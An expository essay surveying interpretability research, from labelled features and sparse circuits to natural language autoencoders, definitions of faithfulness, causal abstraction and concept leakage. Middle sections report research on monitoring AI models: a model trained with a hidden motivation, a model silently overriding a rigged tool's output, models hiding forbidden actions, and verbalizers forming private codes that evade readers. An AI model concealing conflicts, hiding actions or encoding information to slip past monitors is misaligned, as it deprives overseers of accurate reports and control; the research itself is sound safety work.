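"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts, so the list "dog, man, biting" fits both sentences. A model that has to predict who needs treatment must also represent who bit whom, which the list leaves out.

Adding roles to the labels, such as "dog as attacker" and "man as victim", works for a sentence that describes one event but not for one that describes two. If a dog bites a man while a cat scratches a girl, the list contains two attackers and two victims but doesn't show who attacked whom. Labelling each complete event would remove the ambiguity, but 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs make 100 million possible events, about three times the number of features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

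Supporters of labelling can reply that a language model has a separate representation at every token, so the features active on "man" may differ between the two sentences. They can also link features across positions and layers with attribution graphs. This is a good reply, but it concedes much of the point, because a large part of the explanation then comes from the links. A list at the last step, like Steerling-8B's, is especially limited because it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed which concepts to activate.

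Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to almost every neuron in the next step. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They then isolated a circuit for each of several simple tasks by removing as much of the model as they could without making it fail the task. To remove a part, they fixed it at its average activation.

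One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

- One neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the quoted text, an attention head (a part that copies information between positions) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The copied value determines which mark the model writes.

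A person can follow this circuit from beginning to end and predict what would happen if either neuron failed. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. But the explanation still relies on names for the two neurons. The sparse weights add a short list of connections between named parts, so the study is better evidence that labels are insufficient than that they are unnecessary.

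A weight-sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, Gao and colleagues estimate. They had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than Steerling-8B has. They have early results on using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one, which would avoid some of the extra computation.

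In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that ordinary networks are already readable. Cammarata objects to starting from a list of hypothesised features and trying to extract them all, and proposes studying a network's own neurons and connections instead. Much of the evidence concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together (superposition). Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata concludes that design problems and weak tools, not superposition, had made the layer look incoherent.

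Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models, where Elhage and colleagues had found that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare. If it holds there too, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, but they would still have good reason to label neurons. Neurons that each have one clear meaning would be the easiest basis to label, and the network itself computes with them.

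### Concepts that people have no name for

A model may have concepts that people have no words for, which limits how well labels can describe it. Bereska and Gavves cite adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Some researchers interpret these alterations as features that are meaningful to the model but not to people. Bereska and Gavves expect such features to become more common as models surpass human abilities, and recommend defining features without requiring that people understand them.

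Chess is a good domain for finding such concepts, because programs play it far better than people do and experts can judge the results. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its representations that separated positions along its preferred line of play from positions along a worse line. Many such directions could be meaningless, so they applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did.

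They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four chess grandmasters. Each player first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave the players a name or a verbal definition for any of the concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last round than in the first.

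Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The result is still a problem for anyone who plans to label a model with existing words, whether from a dictionary, a database or a language model. A label like "sacrifices a pawn" might describe a typical example accurately but miss what the examples have in common.

This is not a problem for directions, since each of these concepts was a direction. The grandmasters' improvement also suggests that people can learn a concept first and name it later, as chess players presumably did with every term they now use. The name would then be useful only to people who had seen the examples, so it wouldn't make the model transparent to anyone else.

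Another option is to show people examples instead of named directions. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) write a representation as a weighted average of the representations of cases the user already knows. On the earlier sport and money axes, the story about a transfer fee was at (1, 3). If the user knows a match report at (2, 0) and a set of bank results at (0, 6), the story's representation is the average of those two. The same weights explain its score for "club", because the two known texts score 4 and 6 and the story scores 5. The weights explain the score in this way only when the step from representation to output is linear.

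A doctor could use the method to see a risk prediction as a mixture of past patients. If no mixture comes close, the remaining distance shows the doctor that the chosen cases can't explain this one. The doctor still has to work out which aspects of the past patients matter, so Crabbé and colleagues also calculate how much each input, such as a patient's age, contributes to the match. Those inputs already have names, so the method relies on labels for the data instead of labels for the representation.

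### Describing a representation in sentences

Unlike a sentence, a list of concepts such as "man", "dog" and "bite" can't show who bit whom. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to describe representations in free text.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, answers questions about a model's representations. The researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its representations as it processes an ordinary message. They then train a second model to take those representations as input and answer questions such as how the first model will speak, with the correct answers taken from the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues later called such models activation oracles, and found that training them first to reconstruct the text that produced a representation improves their answers.

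Researchers can check these tools on new questions with known answers, but they mostly want to use them when nobody knows the answer, for example to find out whether a model is concealing something. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that known answers are available only for a narrow range of cases, so the tools have to generalise well beyond the cases where they can be checked.

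Their own method, developed at Anthropic, needs no known answers. A natural language autoencoder rebuilds a representation h, as a sparse autoencoder does, but from a text instead of a few active features. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns h into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and produces a new vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h. The score is

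1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average representation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it is always exactly right.

The text can score well without making sense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each representation. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. After full training, the score is 0.6 to 0.8.

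The free-text descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. The researchers used labelled features to check this, in an attribution graph that supported it.

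The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's representation. The rhyme changed about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, describes a harder test. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it without the training data. The auditor usually failed, but it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

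### When the text is wrong

The main risk is that the verbalizer makes things up. For the rabbit poem, it quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, as were statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens compared with those that appeared once. These rules of thumb are helpful, but they come from statements that anyone can check against the text, and nobody can check statements that attribute a suspicion to the model in that way.

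Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is at fault, because a text can contain enough information to identify a representation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if the verbalizer always writes "a story about bees" when the text is about football, and the reconstructor learns to turn "bees" into the representation of football, the reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false. Steerling-8B's scores have a similar weakness, since the parts add up regardless of how they are labelled.

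*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens. It reports that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the true description was known. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar tool by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right representation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same representations.

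Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information doesn't depend on odd wording. But this test would miss a code in which a sentence about bees stood for football, because the sentence would still be about bees in French. Their more relevant result is that deleting a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements were true.

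Longer training may not help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions revealed things such as a fabrication the model had not admitted. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some later fell. They reduced false claims with several changes to the method, some of which let the verbalizer use more than one layer and position. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reward instead. Their reconstructor predicts the whole range of representations that would fit a description rather than a single best guess, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

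A named direction is easier to test than a free-text description, because researchers can compare its activation with its label on thousands of texts. The verbalizer writes a new description each time, and each one can be wrong in a different way. Free text is also slow to produce, because each representation takes hundreds of tokens to describe. It doesn't solve the problem of the chess concepts either, because the verbalizer can only use existing words.

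### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to break a whole model down into named parts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team, which had built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, followed a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim mainly to fully understand a network's mechanisms through interpretable components and their interactions, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

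Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating representations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But Lindsey also emphasises urgency. Newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Researchers also need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. A team could change its priorities for these reasons even if it still believed a complete list of named directions was possible, so the decision is only weak evidence against the idea.

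## What makes an explanation of a learned space faithful

Nearly everyone in these debates wants explanations to be faithful, but researchers define the word in different ways, and their definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same variable. Madsen and colleagues mention a useful test case, a variable labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. To put numbers on it, suppose the variable is

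z = s + 0.4g,

where s is 1 for a text about sport, g is 1 for a text about a woman, and each is otherwise 0. Suppose also that the weight of z for the output word "team" is 2.

| Text | s | g | z | Contribution to "team" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's tax return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A woman's tax return | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Report on a men's match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Report on a women's match | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

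If z measured only sport, it would have the same value for both tax returns, and the same value for both match reports.

### Reflecting the model's reasoning

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. When a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but false explanation of that prediction may be the worst case.

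Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Their example is a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. This would help users because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

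The definition leaves open how to find out what a model's reasoning is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers fill this gap with three assumptions, which they describe without defending:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

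The first assumption is a problem for any labelled basis. Rotating the sport and money axes by 45 degrees produced a model with identical outputs but different explanations, so under this assumption a method that explains each model on its own axes would count as unfaithful.

The second can misidentify the error. Suppose another variable cancels the extra 0.8 for women. The two match reports are then similar inputs with the same score for "team", but "sports" contributes 2 in one case and 2.8 in the other. The explanation therefore fails, although both numbers are correct and only the label is wrong.

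Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be faithful everywhere, because every explanation leaves something out and the omission will matter for some input. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. By that standard, "sports" describes z accurately for texts about men and less accurately for texts about women, where it leaves 0.8 points unexplained.

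### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues break faithfulness into conditions that researchers can check separately. The first three make up what they call causal faithfulness, and the last two make up semantic faithfulness:

1. Nativeness: the model uses the variables in the explanation to compute its output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how an intervention will change the output before anyone carries it out.
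3. Validity: training prepared the model for interventions of this kind.
4. Interpretation: each label accurately describes what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables together account for at least a chosen share, ζ, of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Agreement has an exact form. If Δℓ is the observed change in a word's score and Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

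|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the largest error the researcher will accept.

The "sports" variable meets the first three conditions. The output layer uses z, so z is native. Setting z to 0 for the report on the women's match should lower the score of "team" by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, and it does, so the error is zero. The intervention is also valid because z was often 0 during training, though setting z to 50 would be invalid.

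The variable fails the fourth condition, because "sports" doesn't explain why a woman's tax return raises z. Madsen and colleagues call this failure leakage, and no check of the numbers would reveal it.

Leakage can improve coverage. If the rest of the model adds 0.7 to the score of "team" for the women's match, z supplies 2.8 points out of 3.5, or 80%. Sport alone supplies only 2 points, or 57%.

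Steerling-8B is designed to satisfy all five criteria. The sum at the last step is meant to provide nativeness and agreement, training on masked text to provide validity, and the annotations and additional losses to provide interpretation and coverage.

Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after training can't guarantee these conditions. They classify sparse autoencoders as violating agreement because a feature that helps rebuild a representation need not affect the output. Training an autoencoder indeed doesn't guarantee agreement, but researchers can measure it afterwards, and the predictions were fairly good in the case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to both kinds of model, since they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking.

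The fourth condition requires someone to decide whether a label is accurate, but this conflicts less with the ban on human judgement than it seems to. People can judge whether a text is about sport without knowing anything about the model, and a researcher can then compare their answers with z. The ban does apply to asking people whether "sports" sounds like a good reason for the output.

### Alignment with the reader's concepts

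*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability relative to the concepts of the particular person reading the explanation, because a doctor may need a word like "intraepithelial" that means nothing to most patients.

They picture someone with a knob for each of these concepts. Turning the "sport" knob changes how much a text is about sport and leaves everything else alone, while the person watches the model's variables. The person can safely transfer the name "sport" to a variable if the two are aligned. In the simplest case, alignment has two requirements:

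- The variable depends on only one of the concepts. As long as that concept stays fixed, changing anything else doesn't move the variable.
- As the concept increases, the variable's average value always rises or always falls.

The variable z fails the first requirement, because changing the players from men to women moves it from 1 to 1.4 while the amount of sport stays fixed. A variable could fail only the second requirement if it were highest for texts with a moderate amount of sport, because a low value could then mean either no sport or a lot of it.

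The definition relies on deliberate changes because concepts often occur together in ordinary data. If most match reports in a collection are about men, even a variable that encodes only sport, z = s, helps to predict gender. It is still aligned with sport, because changing only the players' gender wouldn't affect its value.

Marconato and colleagues similarly define leakage as how much the labelled variables help predict a quantity that depends only on factors the labels don't cover. They measure it as the difference in the average log probability given to the correct answer between the best predictor that uses the labelled variables and the best one that doesn't. The experimenter sets those factors independently of the labelled concepts, so a coincidental correlation in the data doesn't count as leakage.

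For z, the quantity can be gender itself, with equal numbers of men and women. Without z, the best predictor gives each answer a probability of one half and scores −ln 2, or about −0.69. With z, it gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and scores 0, because the values 0 and 1 occur only for men and 0.4 and 1.4 only for women. The leakage is therefore about 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely answers, even though gender changes z less than half as much as sport does.

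Alignment rules out leakage. If a variable depends only on sport, and gender varies independently of sport, the variable contains no information about gender. But a variable that doesn't leak may still not be aligned, because it can depend only on sport in a scrambled way that is impossible to read.

Marconato and colleagues also allow a group of variables to match a group of concepts, provided the reader can follow how one group changes with the other. Two coordinates that together give an object's position are one example, and the circle for the days of the week could be another.

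Perfect alignment isn't strictly necessary, because small differences in meaning rarely prevent people from understanding each other. It also isn't sufficient, because a reader can still be confused or overwhelmed. More importantly, alignment doesn't show that the model uses the variable, and neither does an accurate linear probe. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat alignment and faithfulness as independent. Alignment is the match between the reader's concepts and the labelled variables, while faithfulness is the match between those variables and the model.

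### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction tests whether a model computes in the way the labels suggest. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named steps, then checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is an early application. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the idea to explain what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

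They give the example of an algorithm that receives four binary digits. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then whether those two answers are the same. A small network does the same task. Two of its neurons, ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃), correspond to the check on the last two digits, because they have equal values only when x₃ and x₄ are equal. The test, called an interchange intervention, has three steps:

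1. Run both on a base input, such as 0, 0, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the final answer is "different". The two neurons have the values 0 and 1.
2. Run both on a source input, such as 0, 0, 1, 1. Both pairs match, and both neurons have the value 0.
3. Run the base input again, with the result of the second check copied from the source. The algorithm now answers "same". Copying the two zeros into the neurons makes the network answer "same" as well.

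The network implements the algorithm if the two give the same answer after every such swap. Developers can also build the test into training, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes.

For the "sports" variable, the algorithm would check whether the text is about sport and, if it is, add 2 to the score of "team". If the men's match report is the base and the women's is the source, the check gives the same result for both, so the swap changes nothing in the algorithm. In the network, the swap raises z from 1 to 1.4 and the score of "team" by 0.8, so z does not match the "sports" variable.

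The same swap satisfies the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, because the explanation predicts a rise of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The agreement condition compares the explanation's number with the effect of changing z, while the swap test compares z with the concept its label names.

But researchers often compare only the most likely output, not the scores. If a difference of 0.8 points never changes which word ranks first, z passes the swap test even though it still carries hidden information.

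### When the mapping does the work

Swapping individual neurons works only if the network stores each step's result in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore usually transform the representation first with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of the new variables, and transform the result back.

This freedom raises an old problem. Geiger and colleagues recall that philosophers once thought a physical system carried out a computation if some mapping matched the system's states to those of the computation. Critics replied that this standard made such claims trivial, and many philosophers concluded that a stricter one was needed.

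*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for causal abstraction. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. One can therefore build a map that identifies the exact input from its representation, calculates what the algorithm would answer after a swap of its internal values, and selects activations that make the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer, the match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

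The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They gave language models sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm computes the answer from the order of the names. With a complicated enough map, the models gave the algorithm's answer after every swap, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

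Restricting the maps makes the test informative again. With linear maps, which can only turn or reflect the axes, success on swaps rose during training roughly in step with the largest model's ability to do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs, as in the four-digit example, linear maps were much less successful at finding the intermediate answers in the last layer. Complicated maps found them in every layer, so their success didn't show where the network kept the information.

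Restricting the maps to linear ones relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If the network stores the relevant information nonlinearly, linear maps will miss some of it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

Testing the map on new kinds of cases is probably a better safeguard, because it requires no assumption about how the network stores information. Success on swaps was low when the test sentences contained names missing from the map's training data, a problem that ordinary held-out sentences weren't enough to expose.

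Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with another example about gender, in which a hypothetical neuron is added to a language model. The neuron is 1 when the subject of a sentence is a woman and −1 when it is a man. It has no outgoing connections, so the model can't use it. Another direction in the same layer controls the verb.

Suppose the model writes "is" when the second coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive. The first coordinate is the gender neuron, and singular subjects have a second coordinate of −0.5, so "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5). If we replace only the man's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the woman's, both coordinates increase by 1. This gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The swap makes it seem that the model chooses the verb by gender, although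 it doesn't use the gender neuron to choose it.

The researchers found such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a match under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Nativeness alone would exclude the gender neuron. It's less clear whether nativeness would exclude the diagonal, since the model uses one of the two directions that make up the diagonal.

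*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between the network and the algorithm under interventions doesn't establish which part of the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Labelling a particular direction as one of those variables requires additional evidence that the direction represents it.

### Predicting what the model will do

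Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by whether a user's reasoning leads to the same answers as the model's. A model m is interpretable to a user h if, for every input x,

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)),

where τ translates the model's terms into the user's. One can translate the input and let the user work out the answer, or run the model and translate its answer, and the two results must be the same. They call this inference equivariance.

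In their example, the inputs are pictures of zeros and ones. The model receives two numbers for each picture, which translate as whether the digit is a one and whether it is red. Its output translates as whether the digit is even. For a zero that isn't red, the model outputs 1, meaning "even", and a user who knows the digit isn't a one also concludes that it is even.

Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user. In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero and colleagues compare two users of a model that is likely to output "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student who can only add up weighted evidence can't predict the output, but a researcher can by including a correction for cases where both conditions hold.

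Interpretability is also a matter of degree, because the two results may agree for only some inputs. Checking every input is usually impossible, since even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking the combinations of a small set of concepts instead, provided the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the output. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have only 1,024 combinations.

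A user who believes the label "sports" would predict that z adds nothing to the score of "team" for a woman's tax return, when it adds 0.8. The user's predictions would be wrong for both texts about women and right for both texts about men. But a user who has watched the model for long enough might learn to expect the extra 0.8 and predict every score correctly, whatever the variable is called.

Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the translation to be sound, meaning that the translated term applies to the same things as the original. Translating "z is above zero" as "the text is about sport" isn't sound, because the woman's tax return has z above zero but isn't about sport.

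In the later paper, they call a user's ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)". The variables must also mean what the user takes them to mean, and the model must combine them in a way the user can reason about. They write that concept bottleneck models meet the requirement about meaning by construction, and that sparse autoencoders fail the one about how variables are combined.

Their verdict on bottleneck models is too generous. Marconato and colleagues point out that annotating every concept doesn't prevent leakage, and the knee model with λ = 0.01 kept its names even after its values had stopped matching them.

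### Where the verdicts differ

Three variables show how the standards differ. The first is z. The second and third both measure only sport, but the model doesn't use the second, and the third contributes only 5% of the score.

| Variable | Five conditions | Alignment with "sport" | Swap test | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport mixed with gender | Fails interpretation | Fails | Fails if gender can change the output | Wrong for texts about women |
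| Sport, ignored by the model | Fails nativeness | Passes | Fails | Wrong |
| Sport, 5% of the score | Fails coverage | Passes | Passes if the algorithm includes the rest of the model | Usually impossible |

The standards differ least on the variable that the model ignores, which fails all of them except alignment. Marconato and colleagues never offered alignment as evidence that a model uses a variable. The standards differ more on the last variable, because a true account of a small part of a model is acceptable for some purposes and useless for others.

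Steerling-8B's scores are exact sums, so agreement holds with ξ = 0 as long as the residual stays fixed. But its nativeness is debatable, because the residual keeps the outputs the same as they would be without the concept module.

Alignment depends on whose concepts count, because the variables are learned from an annotator network that may apply a label differently than a given reader would. A causal abstraction of the whole model would need an algorithm that leads from the prompt to the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't provide one.

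The choice of standard matters most when people use labels to look for something. Someone who wants a model to write "team" less often can turn z down and get the effect the explanation predicts. But suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender. If z is one of its variables, the auditor will find "sports" but not gender among the listed reasons, and may wrongly clear the model.

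## Whether predictions rest on what the labels say

The "sports" variable that also contains gender is invented, but trained models often have variables like it. Suppose a bottleneck model tells gulls from crows using a single concept, "has wings", and the concept's score is 0.91 for every gull and 0.97 for every crow. Both scores correctly indicate that the bird has wings. But the output layer can use the difference between them to identify every bird, by answering "gull" below 0.94 and "crow" above it. The explanation for each answer is that the bird has wings, which can't be the reason for the answer because it's equally true of the other species.

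This is leakage, like the gender information hidden in "sports". A model can also bypass its labelled variables by sending information to the output through an unlabelled part. Either way, a person can confirm every label against the photographs and still not know what the predictions depend on.

### Odd and even digits

Margeloiu and others (2021) pointed out that variables leak when a model learns its concepts and outputs jointly. This is unsurprising, because joint training rewards the model for storing anything that helps with the output. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) then showed for the first time that leakage occurs without this reward.

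The researchers used the task of classifying images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, so a predictor given the correct values could only guess, and would be right half the time. The researchers trained one network to predict the two concepts, without odd or even labels. They then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the first network's two probabilities, and it was right 69% of the time.

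This works because the probability of "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine, for example, probably looks more like a four than a zero does. The probability therefore contains some information about which digit the image shows. Checking the concept predictions for mistakes wouldn't expose the problem, because "no" is the right answer for every image.

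One possible fix is to round the scores, so that 0.91 and 0.97 both become "yes". Mahinpei and colleagues tested yes-or-no values with meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of images and labelled each image "yes" or "no" by which side of each boundary it fell on. The table shows how often a network could then tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | From yes-or-no values | From scores with decimals |
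|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given the images themselves was right 99% of the time. So rounding removes a lot of information, but a hundred yes-or-no answers are still enough to tell images apart fairly well, even when the questions are meaningless.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left a relevant property off the concept list. The data had three independent yes-or-no properties, and the correct output was "yes" if at least two of them held, but the model had variables for only two. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third, so the two alone allow at most 75% accuracy. With a moderate or small weight on the concept loss, the jointly trained model was more than 90% accurate because its two variables also encoded the third property.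 The researchers then added an unlabelled variable that could have encoded the third property instead. The property did not reliably move there, and the labelled variables still encoded some of it.

### Measuring leakage

If the concepts can't fully determine the answer, one can measure leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the maximum the concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with small photographs of clothing in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their eight concepts is "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A predictor that receives the true concepts gets 60% of the photographs right. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 91.2%, so at least 31 points came from something other than the concepts. When the researchers replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell towards 60%, because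 each correction overwrote the decimals in the predicted values that the model relied on.

This measure can't detect leakage in the version of the bird data that Koh and colleagues prepared. The 112 concepts in that version identify the species completely, so the true concepts allow 100% accuracy, and no model can exceed that however much its variables leak.

Mutual information avoids this problem. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. With equal numbers of gulls and crows, the uncertainty about the species, H(y), is one bit. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure from earlier work that compares a predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c:

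leakage = (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y), or 0 if this is negative.

The true value of "has wings" is the same for every bird, so I(c; y) is 0. The scores 0.91 and 0.97 determine the species exactly, so I(ĉ; y) is one bit and leakage is 1, the maximum. If 0.97 instead occurred for 90% of the crows and 10% of the gulls, the score would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the species, and leakage would be 0.53. An output layer that used the score would still be right 90% of the time.

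A similar formula measures leakage between concepts by comparing how much two predicted concepts have in common with how much the true ones do. In a model that classified news articles with their pictures, Moreau and colleagues found that the two kinds of leakage rose together, and that concepts the model detected poorly leaked more about the answer. They therefore added a squared version of the first measure to the training loss, which penalizes variables that contain more or less information about the answer than their concepts do.

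Because the measure is a difference, it can miss leakage. A variable that has lost half the useful information in its own concept and gained as much from elsewhere scores 0. The measure also applies to one variable at a time, so it misses anything that shows up only in a combination of variables.

### Making a variable hold only its concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a variable for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other things as well. So even though the model has few variables, in the worst case one of them could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective.

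Their remedy also requires the model to predict the variable from the concept, which is possible only if the variable contains nothing else. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalise the squared distance from the target. These targets apply to the score before the model converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Before that conversion, the gull's 0.91 is about 2.3 and the crow's 0.97 is about 3.5, so the penalty pulls both towards 3. The model also adds random noise to each variable, which makes any small remaining difference hard to use.

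To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the variables removed, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table compares an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model and their own model with the strictest penalty they tried.

| Images | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: bottleneck | Leakage: strict | Accuracy: bottleneck | Accuracy: strict |
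|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
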